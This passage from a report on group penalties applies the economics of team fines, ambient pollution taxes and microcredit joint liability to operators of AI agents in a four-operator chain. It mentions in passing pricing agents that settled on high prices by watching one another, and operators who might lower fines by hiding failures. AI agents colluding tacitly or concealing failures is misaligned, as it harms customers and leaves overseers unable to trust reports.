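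An investigation usually rules out the least likely suspects first. Suppose the enforcer has narrowed 200 people down to 50, with an even chance that the culprit is among them. It could fine all 50 people $500 each, or fine only the 25 likeliest suspects $1,000 each. The total collected is the same, and so is the amount that innocent people pay. But because the 25 people dropped are the less likely suspects, the chance of including the culprit falls by less than half while the fine doubles. This raises the culprit's expected fine, so the enforcer can spend less on investigating and keep the same deterrence.

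In the four-operator example, it therefore helps to fine a short list of suspects. Suppose tracing identifies the right operator 70% of the time, but the culprit is one of its top two suspects 90% of the time. Fining both requires a fine of 80/0.9, or about 89, on each, which is within the limit of 100. Each careful operator is on the list in half of the unavoidable failures, so it loses 0.02 × ½ × 89 = 0.89 per job. That is much less than the 1.6 it would lose if everyone were fined. Fining only the top suspect would reduce the loss to 0.57, but would require a fine of 114, which no operator could pay. When stakes are limited, a designer should therefore try fining two or three suspects before fining the whole group.

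### Fining a member at random

Drawing one member by lot has a far harsher precedent. Miceli describes how Roman commanders punished units by executing one soldier in ten at random, because they would have lost too many men by executing a whole unit.

The modern version comes from environmental economics. *The Economics of Non-Point-Source Pollution* (Xepapadeas, 2011) describes pollution, such as farm runoff, where a regulator can measure the total in the water but cannot tell who released how much. In 1991, Xepapadeas had proposed subsidizing polluters for reducing pollution and, if the total was still too high, fining one of them at random and distributing the fine to the others. He argued that this would balance the payments, leaving no surplus for the regulator.

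If one of the four operators is drawn at random to pay 320 and the fine is shared among the other three, each of them receives about 107. An operator then has a one-in-four chance of losing 320 and a three-in-four chance of gaining 107, which average out to zero, so a risk-neutral operator would have no reason to fear the fine. *Budget Balancing Incentive Mechanisms* (Herriges, Govindasamy and Shogren, 1992) showed that Xepapadeas's scheme fails when firms are risk-neutral and can work only if they are sufficiently risk-averse. Random fines that the regulator keeps do not have this problem.

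In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) compared the two kinds of fine in an experiment in Costa Rica. They did not return the fines to the players, who were 74 students and 32 managers of coffee mills, which pollute rivers when they wash the fruit. Players worked in pairs, and each chose to remove between zero and three units of pollution. Removing more units cost a player more, but each unit earned the pair a subsidy. A pair that removed fewer than four units in total was fined 34. Under the collective rule, the players split the subsidy and the fine equally. Under the random rule, one paid the whole fine and the other took the whole subsidy. Average payoffs were the same under both rules, and society did best when each player removed two units.

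The table gives the share of rounds in which both players did so. Each player played five rounds under one rule, then five under the other with a new partner.

| Players | Order of the rules | Under the rule played first | Under the rule played second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, 16 pairs | Collective, then random | 25% | 60% |
| Students, 21 pairs | Collective, then random | 35% | 47% |
| Students, 16 pairs | Random, then collective | 36% | 59% |

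Each group did better under whichever rule it played second. Alpízar and colleagues concluded that the players were learning and that the two rules worked about equally well. One of their tests needs correcting because the pooled table gives the students who began with random fines the same figures as the other student group, and the totals are too large for 16 pairs playing five rounds. The percentages reported for each round, which the table above uses, still support their conclusion, because 35% and 36% are almost the same.

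Pairs of students that missed the best outcome usually removed too little pollution, while the managers were about as likely to remove too much as too little. Every manager who paid a random fine removed more pollution afterwards, but only about half of the fined students did, and often for just one round.

The rules performed less well than theory predicted, but the payoffs gave the players little reason to comply. If one player removed two units, the other earned 74 by doing the same and 72 by removing only one, a difference worth about 17 cents to a manager. Removing two units was also risky, because a player who did so earned only 32 if the partner removed one, compared with 47 if both removed one. The experiment therefore measured, in large part, whether players trusted their partners. A larger fine might have produced better results.

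*Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* reports a later experiment that gives less reason to expect learning to help. Neither collective nor random fines led players to the efficient outcome, and players with experience of similar rules removed even less pollution than those without it. A scheme combining taxes and subsidies did better.

Neither experiment gives a designer a good reason to prefer random fines, and some participants in Alpízar and colleagues' experiment privately complained that random fines were unfair. Random fines also require every operator to be able to pay a larger amount. If four operators can each pay at most 100, a random fine of 320 is impossible.

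### Punishing the innocent, and whether consent answers the objection

The main moral objection to a group fine is that it takes money from people who did nothing wrong. Miceli adds that it marks every member as guilty, which may encourage further discrimination against the group.

The harm can begin well before a fine. Dillbary and Miceli describe the arrest of more than 200 people, including journalists and medical and legal observers, at protests during the US presidential inauguration in January 2017. By 2018 prosecutors had dropped all the remaining charges, but the defendants had already suffered serious financial and emotional harm. An operator under suspicion may similarly lose customers and have to pay lawyers, whatever the verdict.

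The objection also applies to fining one suspect. When all four operators are careful, any operator identified by tracing is innocent. At *q* = 0.7, fining one suspect takes 114 from an innocent operator, while fining all four takes 80 from each. The individual fine takes less in total and wrongs fewer operators, but the operator it wrongs loses more.

Dillbary and Miceli are more worried that enforcers will ignore the innocent altogether. An enforcer that does not count innocent people's losses can save money by investigating less and punishing more people. A platform that hosts AI agents would have the same incentive, especially if it kept the fines.

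One answer is that some members share the blame. Miceli observes that modern group penalties tend to survive where people see the other members as partly to blame, as with sanctions on a country that shelters terrorists. An operator is partly to blame in this sense if its agent passed on an obviously garbled prescription, but not if the agent made every check it had agreed to make.

A stronger answer is that the members accepted the terms in advance. An operator that knows it will pay 80 after every failure can add 1.6 to its price for each job. The fine then resembles an insurance premium more than a punishment. Miceli similarly argues that under liability insurance, nobody is wrongly punished as long as each member's premium reflects the risk that member adds.

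This answer is most convincing when members choose one another. Dillbary and Miceli contrast the groups in their model, which an enforcer selects, with villagers who form their own groups to guarantee one another's loans. A villager can refuse to join anyone known to be unreliable. An operator cannot do this if a coordinating agent picks the other agents during the task. The operator also cannot work out a fair price, because the figure of 1.6 assumes that all four operators are careful, and a single careless partner raises the expected fine to 0.07 × 80 = 5.6 per job.

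Consent also means little if an operator cannot realistically refuse. If one platform controls most of the available work, an operator must accept its terms or leave the business. Money deposited in advance does not prove that the operator chose freely either. Dillbary and Miceli cite reports that police in Bengaluru required protest organisers to sign indemnity bonds, and an organiser may sign one only because there is no other way to get permission.

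Even a freely given agreement covers only the penalties it describes. An operator that agreed to a fine of 80 has not agreed to be expelled from the platform or publicly named as at fault. The operator's customers have not agreed to any penalty. If repeated group fines forced the pharmacy to close, its patients would lose access to it because of failures that neither they nor the pharmacy had caused.

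## Setting the size of the penalty

A fine of 80 on each of the four operators makes all of them careful, but it collects 320 for a failure that caused 200 in harm. Operators will ask why they should pay more than the damage. The obvious alternative is to divide the 200 among them, which compensates the client in full and leaves nothing over. Economists call this budget balance.

### Splitting the harm equally

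If the four operators split the cost of the harm equally, each pays 50 after a failure. An operator's care makes failure 5 percentage points less likely, so it saves that operator 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 per job on average. Care costs 4, so every operator does better by skipping it, whatever the others do.

All four operators are worse off than if they had all been careful. When none is careful, each can expect to pay 0.22 × 50 = 11 per job. If all four were careful, each would spend 4 on care and expect to pay 0.02 × 50 = 1, for a total of 5. But no operator gains by becoming careful alone, because its expected total would rise from 11 to 4 + 0.17 × 50 = 12.5.

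This is free-riding. An operator's care prevents 10 of expected harm, but the operator that paid for it gets only a quarter of the benefit. The share shrinks quickly in larger groups. *階層組織の失敗* (Uno 鵜野, 2024), a Japanese review of the economics of team penalties, describes a bonus plan that Du Pont introduced in its fibres division in 1988. If a marketing specialist there saves $10,000 of advertising money and half of it goes into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, her own share is 25 cents.

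An equal split would work if care cost less than 2.5. It would also work if only two operators shared the job, because each would then pay 100 and care would save it 5. With four operators, charging two of them 100 each and the others nothing would make those two careful and reduce the total cost per job from 44 under an equal split to 32. But no division of 200 can make all four careful, because each operator must face a loss of at least 80 before it takes care.

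### Holmström's theorem

In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) showed that the difficulty is general. His model concerns a team that shares its output, but the same argument applies to a team that shares a loss. Each of *n* members chooses how much to spend on care. Outsiders can see only the total harm *H*, so member *i*'s penalty, *pᵢ*(*H*), can depend only on *H*.

Spending is efficient when the last unit that each member spends reduces the harm by exactly one unit. Below that level, another unit of care would save more than it costs, and above it, less. But a member that considers only its own costs stops when the last unit it spends reduces its own *penalty* by one unit. The member therefore stops at the efficient level only if its penalty rises by one for every extra unit of harm:

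*pᵢ*′(*H*) = 1 for every member *i*.

Under budget balance, the penalties add up to *H* at every level of harm, so the rates at which they rise must add up to 1:

*p*₁′(*H*) + … + *pₙ*′(*H*) = 1.

If every rate is 1, however, they add up to *n*. Both conditions can hold only for a team of one.

In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border (2004) calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only penalties that change smoothly, and a designer might prefer one that jumps at some level of harm. His full proof does not assume smoothness. If harm rises by a small amount *ε* above its level under efficient care, any member could have caused the rise by saving about *ε* on care. Since nobody knows which member did, every member's penalty has to rise by at least about *ε*, for a total of at least about *nε*. But budget balance allows the penalties to rise by only *ε* in total, whether or not they jump.

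The theorem applies when members can finely adjust how much care they take. The four operators face a yes-or-no choice, so a fine of 80 is enough. If they could choose among many precautions at different prices, each would choose correctly only if it had to pay the full 200 after a failure, for a total of 800.

The theorem also assumes that the designer sees a single total. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, considers what happens when the designer can measure several results. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that efficient care is then almost always compatible with budget balance, without charging anyone more than it can pay, as long as

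(total number of choices the members make) / (*n* − 1) < number of results measured.

Four operators with one choice each give 4/3, so two measurements would be enough. In the pharmacy chain, these might be the size of any dosing error and the length of any delivery delay. The second measurement would help only if it gave new information about whose care was lacking, which it would not do if every lapse affected the dose and the delay in the same proportion.

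### Who should receive the surplus

With only one measurement, efficient penalties add up to more than the harm, and someone other than the members has to receive the difference. If the four operators paid 80 each, compensated the client with 200 and shared the remaining 120, each would get 30 back. Each operator's net penalty would be 50 again, and all four would stop taking care.

A promise to destroy the surplus is hard to keep because, once a bad result is known, all the members would rather cancel the contract and share the money (Rasmusen 1987, *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*). Holmström's solution is to promise the surplus to an outsider, who will insist on the penalty. He thought this gave firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships, whose members share everything they produce.

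The outsider now profits when the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this could undermine the whole arrangement. In Uno's account of their argument, the outsider secretly pays one member to fall slightly short, then collects a penalty from the whole team that is larger than the bribe. Eswaran and Kotwal offered this problem as an explanation of why firms pay for supervision when a group penalty would apparently be cheaper.

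An outsider could easily bribe one of the four operators to be careless. At a fine of 80 each, an outsider who compensates the client keeps 120 from each failure. One careless operator causes 5 more failures per 100 jobs, so the outsider gains 0.05 × 120 = 6 per job before paying the bribe. The operator is almost indifferent between care and carelessness at this fine, so a tiny bribe would be enough. Raising the fine makes the problem worse. At 200 each, the operator would want a bribe of at least 6 per job, but the outsider would gain 0.05 × 600 = 30.

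The economist Martin Gaynor replied in 1989 that members who can see the result can dismiss an outsider they suspect. According to Uno, his argument relies on a careful team never falling short in this model, so a single bad result proves that someone has cheated. Real jobs also fail by accident. Four careful operators would still see 2 failures in every 100 jobs, and they would need a long record to tell a corrupt outsider from bad luck.

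A related worry arose at Du Pont, whose plan paid employees no bonus if profits fell below 80% of the target. A union official at one nylon plant said workers feared that managers would write down the value of assets to wipe out the year's profit. The managers kept the accounts, so they would not have needed to bribe anyone to do this. The official also asked how anyone could check whether the division had met its target.

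For AI agents, the designer should therefore avoid giving the surplus to a platform that also decides whether a job has failed. Giving it to the client is also risky, because a client that received 320 for 200 of harm would gain from every failure and might supply bad instructions. A better choice is a body that neither takes part in the jobs nor decides whether they failed, though even that body could in principle bribe an operator.

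### Punishing every member but one

Rasmusen showed that a team can do without the outsider if its members dislike risk. Under his "massacre" contract, a bad result triggers a lottery that one member wins and all the others lose. The losers pay more than the harm, and the winner receives the excess, so the budget balances.

Suppose each of the four operators can lose at most 100. After a failure, three of them pay 100 each, the client receives 200, and the fourth operator receives the remaining 100. Each operator then has a three-in-four chance of losing 100 and a one-in-four chance of gaining 100, for an average loss of 50. A risk-neutral operator would treat this the same as an equal split and not take care. An operator that dreaded the likely loss much more than it valued the possible gain might be careful.

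The contract depends on risk aversion, which normally makes good incentives harder to design. The draw replaces the extra money that Holmström's outsider would have taken. For the contract to work, members must be risk-averse enough or have enough to lose. A large company that handles thousands of jobs would probably care only about the average outcome, and an operator that could insure against the draw would have little reason to fear it.

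A different draw could make one operator pay 100 and the other three about 33 each. The average is still 50, but the gamble is much milder, so it deters fewer operators. Rasmusen proved that for identical members, if any contract with a balanced budget can produce efficient care, the massacre contract can. It makes the worst possible loss as likely as possible, so it deters carelessness as strongly as the budget allows.

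The proof assumes that careful teams never fail, so nobody suffers the massacre. Rasmusen calls this a major weakness and thinks the contract might well lose its advantage if bad results sometimes happened by chance. A designer who expects accidents should not use this contract. In the example, 2% of jobs fail despite everyone's care, and after each such failure three blameless operators would lose everything they had put at risk.

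The draw also has to happen quickly. Between a failure and the draw, all the members would prefer to cancel the draw and split the loss. Rasmusen suggests holding it automatically as soon as the result is known, or even before. Once the draw has produced a winner, that member will refuse to cancel it.

### Larger groups

An equal split gives each operator less reason to take care as the group grows, because each pays a smaller share of the harm. If ten operators split a harm of 200, each would pay 20 after a failure, and taking care would save an operator only 1 per job. Fining every operator 80 avoids this problem, but the total grows with the group, so ten operators would pay 800 for the same harm.

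The fine may also have to rise with the size of the group. In the four-operator example, one careless operator always adds 5 percentage points to the chance of failure. By contrast, *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) studies teams in which one member's effort is harder to detect as the team grows. Team output is the sum of the members' efforts plus random variation, and the manager punishes everyone if output falls below a threshold. The manager wants a threshold high enough to catch one shirker but low enough that a hard-working team is seldom punished for bad luck.

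If the contributions of a team's *n* members vary independently, each with a standard deviation of *σ*, the team's total has a standard deviation of *σ*√*n*. One shirker who reduces output by *d* therefore lowers the total by *d*/(*σ*√*n*) standard deviations, which is half as many in a team four times as large.

For example, let *d* equal *σ*, and set the threshold so that a hard-working team has a 5% chance of punishment. One shirker raises that chance to about 12.6% in a team of 4, but only to about 8.2% in a team of 16. Shirking adds less than half as much risk in the larger team, so the punishment must be about 2.4 times as large to deter it equally well. Raising the threshold would also help, but it would punish more hard-working teams. Rasmusen and Zenger concluded that large teams must either accept less effort or monitor individuals.

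A platform might face the same problem if it judged a chain by its monthly error rate. In a chain of 16 agents, ordinary variation in the other 15 could easily hide one operator's carelessness. Splitting the chain into smaller groups would help only if the platform could measure each group's results separately.

### A tax on pollution measured only in total

Environmental economists have studied group penalties in more detail than anyone else, because farm runoff, like the faults in this report, is hard to trace to whoever caused it. Weather also affects how much pollution reaches the water, much as accidents cause some failures in the four-operator example.

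Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed a solution that became well known through her 1988 article on the subject. Every farm's payment depends on total pollution *x* and a target *X*:

- above the target: *t*(*x* − *X*) + *k*
- at or below the target: *t*(*x* − *X*), which is then zero or a subsidy

The regulator can use the tax rate *t*, the fixed penalty *k*, or both. Economists call a charge on total pollution an ambient tax.

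If each extra unit of pollution does the same damage, the regulator can use the tax alone by setting *t* equal to that damage. A farm that releases an extra unit then pays for all the damage that unit causes, even though the other farms also pay for it. Each farm therefore bears the full marginal loss that Holmström's theorem requires. The farms' total payments do not match the total damage, but Segerson saw no reason why they should when the government collects them.

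The fixed penalty works through the chance of missing the target:

*k* = (cost of slightly more care) / (resulting rise in the chance of meeting the target).

For the four operators, this is 4/0.05 = 80, the same fine as before. To calculate it, the designer has to know what care costs and how much it helps. A fine of 200 on each operator corresponds to the tax, and to set it the designer needs to know only the harm. Each operator can then compare the cost of any precaution with the harm it would prevent, and choose its own methods. Segerson considered this freedom a major advantage, because farmers know their own land better than a regulator does.

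Under the pure tax, every farm receives credit for the entire improvement when total pollution falls below the target, so the government may pay far more in subsidies than the improvement is worth. Using only the fixed penalty avoids these subsidies but gives nothing to farms that do more than their share. Segerson's combined version allows a low *t* and a larger *k*, which limits the subsidies without weakening the incentive.

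Few governments have tried anything like this. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, give a close example in the Everglades Forever Act, an American law that automatically raises land taxes if a region misses its target for reducing phosphorus. They also discuss the objection that a tax on total pollution works only if polluters realise that their own emissions affect the total. In a group of thousands, a polluter may treat the total as fixed and regard the tax as a cost of doing business.

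### When the members act together

Segerson's calculation assumes that each polluter decides alone, without considering the tax its pollution adds to the others' bills. Polluters that coordinate will consider it. If four farms each pay the full damage from an extra unit of pollution, the group pays four times the damage, so farms that coordinate will spend too much on preventing pollution.

In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) tested a linear and a nonlinear tax on laboratory players. Under both taxes, players who could not communicate produced close to the socially best amount of pollution. When players could communicate, emissions fell considerably below that level, but the regulator could correct this by scaling the tax down.

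They also varied the level of pollution at which the tax began. This did not affect average emissions, but it increased the inefficiency from some players cutting too much and others too little. Average emissions can therefore be close to the target even when there is considerable inefficiency.

Communication made these groups more careful, although letting people who share a penalty talk to each other might seem dangerous. The players could reduce what they paid only by polluting less. Operators of AI agents might also reduce what they pay by hiding failures, which the players could not do.

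For a group that cooperates fully, the corrected tax is the standard tax divided by the number of members. This is called the average Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others. It takes much less money from polluters, but it is too weak if they do not cooperate. *Is the “average Pigouvian tax” robust to the size of the group* (Sarr, Bchir and colleagues, 2021) reports that Suter's team tested this tax on groups of six who could talk freely, and that the groups' emissions did not differ significantly from the social optimum.

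*Nonpoint source pollution*, an experiment with the same tax, found that players had more trouble cooperating and reduced emissions less when they had to pay to communicate, even if they had voted to do so. This matters for companies because negotiating common precautions takes staff time and legal work.

Sarr and colleagues tested whether the tax would still work in larger groups. They put 160 students in Strasbourg into fixed groups of four or eight. In each period, players chose an emission level between 0 and 20. Higher levels earned them more before tax. If the group exceeded its target, every member paid the same tax. Groups could talk before the fifth period and after every fourth period from then on.

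One set of eight-player groups faced the same damage from pollution as the four-player groups. A second set faced less damage, so both the tax and the required cut were smaller. Sarr and colleagues were particularly interested in how much a player would lose by being the only one to cooperate, which they called being the sucker. The table gives results for periods 5 to 20.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 8, lower damage |
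|---|---|---|---|
| Best emission level per player | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Predicted level without cooperation | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Average level chosen | 8.61 | 10.58 | 13.70 |
| Choices at the best level | 78.7% | 59.9% | 84.9% |
| Loss from being the only cooperator | 22.5% | 32.2% | 10.4% |

Doubling the group made cooperation harder but did not eliminate it. Even the less successful groups of eight closed about three-quarters of the gap between the uncooperative prediction and the best level. Emissions drifted upwards over time, so a longer experiment might have shown less cooperation.

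The third column suggests that a large group can cooperate when its members risk little by trusting the others. This evidence is weaker because the difference between the two sets of large groups was significant only at the 7% level. The second set also had to cut its emissions by less, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the lower risk of being the sucker from the effect of the easier task.

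### When the designer does not know whether members coordinate

A regulator that could recognise a cooperative group would give it the lower tax. Millock and Salanié argue that regulators usually can't, because they do not see the agreements, threats and friendships that hold a group together. Letting groups choose from a menu of taxes and rebates does not solve the problem. Cooperative groups cope better with a high tax, so under any such menu they end up with the higher rate and other groups with the lower one, the reverse of what the regulator wants.

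One solution is to let each group of polluters choose between a low tax on its total pollution and individual monitoring, in which the regulator pays to monitor each polluter and charges it for its own emissions. Cooperative groups choose the group tax and uncooperative groups choose monitoring. The only waste is the cost of monitoring the groups that can't cooperate.

The four operators could face a similar choice between a group fine of 50 each and full tracing, with a fine of 200 for the operator found at fault. Suppose that tracing always identifies a careless operator and attributes unavoidable failures to each of the four equally often.

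If the operators coordinate, they will all be careful under the group fine, and each will bear 4 + 0.02 × 50 = 5 per job. Tracing would also cost each of them 4 + 0.02 × ¼ × 200 = 5, plus the cost of logs and investigators, so they would choose the group fine. If they can't coordinate, they will all be careless under the group fine, and each will bear 11 per job. They would then prefer tracing, as long as the logs and investigators cost each operator less than 6 per job.

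This choice would be less attractive with today's tracing methods. An operator that expected investigators to blame the wrong company in a third of cases might accept the group fine even if it did not intend to cooperate. The operators would also have to decide together before the job starts, which strangers brought together by a coordinating agent may be unable to do.

Another approach is to adjust the penalty by trial and error. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013), in *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, tested a rule for regulators who do not know what it costs firms to reduce pollution:

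next period's tax = current tax + *α* × (total pollution − target), but never less than zero.

The number *α* determines how fast the tax changes. The experiment involved 160 students in Tennessee, with taxes on individual emissions in some sessions and on the group total in others. In the later periods, average pollution met the target in every version, but the tax rates settled at different levels because some players cut more than was immediately worthwhile to lower future taxes. In theory, the incentive to do this is stronger under a group tax, since each player pays the rate on everyone's pollution.

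A platform could change its fines in the same way when failure rates rise or fall, but it would need enough jobs to detect the change. Over 100 jobs, the four operators would average 2 failures if all were careful and 7 if one were not, and chance could hide that difference. If serious failures happen once in 10,000 jobs, the platform might wait years to learn whether its fine was too low.

### The right fine for the four operators

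A precaution that makes failure 5 percentage points less likely, as one operator's care does, prevents 10 of expected harm, so someone should buy it if it costs less than 10. The table shows the most that operators would actually pay for it.

| Fine on each operator | Most that one operator acting alone would pay | Most that all four acting together would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 80 | 4 | 16 |
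| 200 | 10 | 40 |

The right fine is 200 each if the operators act alone and 50 each if they coordinate. The equal split that failed at the start therefore works when operators coordinate. A fine of 200 each would lead a coordinated group to spend up to 40 to prevent 10 of harm.

This excess can lead operators to spend too much on prevention. Suppose all four operators are already careful, but 2% of jobs still fail, and a human reviewer who charges 12 per job could prevent those failures. The review would reduce expected harm by only 4 per job. If each operator is fined 50 per failure, a coordinated group would save 0.02 × 200 = 4 per job by hiring the reviewer, so it would decline. If each is fined 200, the group would save 0.02 × 800 = 16 and hire the reviewer, wasting 8 per job.

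A designer who doesn't know whether the operators coordinate may be able to set a fine that works either way. Operators acting alone will be careful if the fine is at least 80. A coordinated group won't hire the reviewer if the fine is below 150, since 0.02 × 4 × 150 = 12. Any fine between these limits gives the right result in both cases. This range exists because the useful precaution costs much less than the wasteful one relative to what it prevents. If the two were similar in this respect, the designer would have to find out how the operators behave.

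Banning communication would not guarantee that operators act alone. Reid and colleagues' pricing agents settled on high prices by watching one another, and careful operators could adopt common precautions in the same way. Even though the Strasbourg players could talk freely, about 40% of choices in the less successful groups of eight missed the best level. A designer should start from how the group formed, because companies that have worked together for years can probably agree on precautions, while companies that meet for a single job probably can't.

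Some members may coordinate while others do not. The clearest case is an operator that runs two of the four agents. If the fine were 200 per agent, this operator would lose 400 after each failure and would spend up to 20 on a precaution worth 10. Charging each operator 200 per failure, however many of its agents took part, prevents this overspending. The designer should likewise charge companies with a common owner as a single operator.

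## Getting members to check one another

A group fine of 80 gives each of the four operators a reason to work carefully. It also gives each one a reason to worry about the others, because a partner's carelessness adds 0.05 × 80 = 4 per job to its expected fine. Supporters of group penalties hope members will therefore check one another. Economists have studied this idea most closely in small loans to poor borrowers.

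### Loans that neighbours guarantee

*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) describes how the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh lent to groups of about five farmers who had chosen one another. Members were responsible for each other's loans, and nobody in a group could borrow again until the group had cleared its debts. About 2% of the bank's loans defaulted, compared with 60–70% at some other rural lenders. Stiglitz attributed the low default rate mainly to neighbours watching each other, which he called peer monitoring. The lenders differed in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that peer monitoring was the main cause.

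Stiglitz modeled how this monitoring could work. Suppose a farmer borrows 100, owes 110, and can choose between two projects. The safe one has a 90% chance of returning 160, and the risky one has a 60% chance of returning 195. If the project fails, it returns nothing and the farmer repays nothing. The safe project returns more on average, 144 against 117. But after repayment, the farmer keeps an average of 0.9 × 50 = 45 from the safe project and 0.6 × 85 = 51 from the risky one. The farmer therefore chooses the risky project, and the bank cannot observe the choice. In Stiglitz's model, the bank protects itself by making smaller loans, which reduce the temptation to take the risk.

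Now suppose two neighbours each promise to pay 50 if the other defaults, as long as their own project has succeeded. Each can then expect 45 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 50) = 40.5 if both choose the safe project, and 51 − (0.6 × 0.4 × 50) = 39 if both choose the risky one. Neighbours who decide together will choose the safe projects, so the bank can offer larger loans or lower interest. The guarantee also makes each farmer's income less predictable, but Stiglitz proved that in his model a small enough guarantee leaves borrowers better off overall.

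This works only if the neighbours decide together. A farmer who secretly switched to the risky project while the neighbour stayed with the safe one could expect 51 − (0.6 × 0.1 × 50) = 48, which is better than 40.5. The guarantee makes farmers pay for a neighbour's default but not for their own, so it helps only when each can see what the other is doing and stop it. Stiglitz assumed that neighbours can see this with almost no effort because they live near each other. A farmer can stop a cheating neighbour by reporting the risky project to the lender, who then takes it over.

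The fine on the four operators is different because the careless operator pays it too. It can therefore make operators more careful even if nobody checks anyone else, and any checking is an additional benefit.

### When one default leads to another

Shared liability can also make repayment worse. Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral*, modelled how borrowers decide whether to repay once their projects have finished, and found both good and bad effects.

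Suppose two borrowers owe 110 each, and the bank will lend to neither again unless it receives the full 220. One project fails. If the successful borrower values future loans at 300, she pays both debts, and the bank receives 110 more than under individual liability. If she values them at 150, she will not pay 220, and paying only her own share would gain her nothing, so she pays nothing. The bank then receives 110 less than under individual liability, where she would have paid her own debt to keep borrowing.

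Besley and Coate also allowed for social sanctions. A borrower who can repay but would rather not may repay anyway to avoid her neighbours' anger, which counts in favour of group liability. That anger does not help when the group owes more than its successful members are willing to cover.

This kind of chain default seems to have happened in India, after a Muslim organisation issued a religious ruling against repaying small loans. Giné and Karlan (2014), in *Group versus individual liability*, summarise a study in which borrowers with loans through several groups tended to default in the groups with more Muslim members, where they would have had to cover more of other people's debts. About 80% of the groups repaid either everything or nothing, but only 20% of neighbourhoods did. Pressure from neighbours would probably have produced the same pattern in neighbourhoods, so the shared debt appears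 to have mattered.

A platform could cause the same problem by demanding 320 from the four operators together and expelling them all unless it received the full amount. If two could not pay, the other two would owe 160 each. An operator that valued its place on the platform at 120 would have paid its own 80, but it would leave rather than pay 160. Separate fines of 80 avoid this, although the platform must accept that some will go unpaid.

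### What happened when lenders changed the rule

Giné and Karlan ran two randomised trials with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. The first covered all 169 of the bank's lending centres on the island of Leyte, where women borrowed in groups of five. If a woman could not pay, her group was liable first and then the whole centre. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank removed this liability in 80 randomly chosen centres. It kept the weekly meetings, where members made their payments in front of one another.

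Over almost three years, Giné and Karlan found no clear change in repayment among the existing borrowers. On average, 0.2% of the money due was late when a loan ended, and removing shared liability lowered this by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2 points. The evidence on longer delays is weaker. About 3.1% of loans still had some amount overdue after 30 days, and the estimated change was 1.1 points, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The article's text reports a fall, but its table shows a rise. If the table is right, a doubling in the share of these late loans is within the margin of error.

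Members of the converted centres seemed to check each other less. They were worse at reporting how many payments others had missed, and newer members were worse at predicting who would miss one. The centres also grew by almost three active borrowers, on an average of about 15.

The second trial took place in 124 villages that were new to the bank. Giné and Karlan assigned 43 to group liability, 41 to individual liability, and 40 to group liability for the first loan only. Default did not differ measurably between the three arrangements. The bank's staff opened centres in only 68 of the villages (27, 23 and 18 respectively), and some loan officers did not want to lend without guarantors. If they avoided the riskier villages, the comparison would understate the benefit of group liability. Officers also spent about 90 more minutes a week on repayments at each individual-liability centre than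 at each group-liability centre, so their work may have replaced some of the members' checking.

*Group Lending or Individual Lending?* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with XacBank and 1,148 women in 40 Mongolian villages. The bank offered group loans in 15 randomly chosen villages, individual loans in another 15, and neither in the remaining 10. Neither kind of loan involved public repayment meetings. Repayment rates did not differ significantly between the two kinds of loan, although the group loans did more to help women start businesses.

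The two kinds of loan were also secured differently. Groups had to save 20% of the loan amount before borrowing, whereas 91% of individual loans had collateral, worth on average almost 90% of the loan. VoxDev's *By allowing risk sharing, joint-liability lending can foster entrepreneurship among microcredit borrowers*, a column on the trial, says that the bank kept other features of the loans constant, which is hard to reconcile with this difference. Group liability may have substituted for collateral in Mongolia, which would make it more useful than it appears from the equal repayment rates.

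Two studies of lenders that moved in the opposite direction, from individual to group loans, found that group liability helped. Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2013), in *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, studied Saath, an Indian lender that switched in 2007. After the switch, borrowers missed fewer loan payments and were 20% less likely to miss a compulsory savings deposit. Mahmud (2019), in *Repaying Microcredit Loans*, found that borrowers' discipline improved significantly after a similar switch in Pakistan.

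| Study | What changed | Effect on repayment | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giné and Karlan, existing centres | Bank removed group liability at random | No clear change | Public meetings continued |
| Giné and Karlan, new villages | Researchers assigned liability at random | No clear difference | Staff avoided some villages |
| Attanasio and colleagues | Researchers assigned liability at random | No significant difference | Individual loans had more collateral |
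| Carpena and colleagues | Lender introduced group liability | Fewer missed payments | Other loan terms changed too |
| Mahmud | Lender introduced group liability | Better discipline | Lender's own switch, not a randomised trial |

### Liability, meetings and social ties

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the Indian lender changed more than liability. Giné and Karlan point out that it also changed its interest rate, its instalments and the way borrowers paid at the same time. Any of these other changes could have reduced missed payments. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance (2010)*, an earlier version of the Indian study, set out to estimate the combined effect of borrowers choosing and monitoring their partners, so its result does not isolate monitoring.

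The Philippine trials come closer to testing liability alone, but their groups met every week. Even without group liability, a woman who could not pay had to admit it in front of neighbours she might later need to borrow from. Liability may add little to repayment when this pressure is already there. Giné and Karlan cite research on a mass default in southern India that fits this explanation. Even after the lender had suspended group liability, borrowers were more likely to repay if the others in their group were close to receiving new loans. The Mongolian trial cannot confirm that meetings are the reason, because it found no difference in repayment without them.

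Defaults were also rare in the Philippine centres, so group liability had few left to prevent. It might matter more in a crisis, when many borrowers want to stop paying at once.

The evidence on social ties is harder to interpret. When the Philippine bank removed group liability, borrowers whom the other members knew less well became more likely to default than better-known ones. Measures of trust between members showed no such pattern. Perhaps the well-known borrowers repaid to protect their standing, regardless of the contract, while the others had needed formal liability to make them repay. Mahmud, by contrast, suggests that group liability may have worked in Pakistan because members already had social connections.

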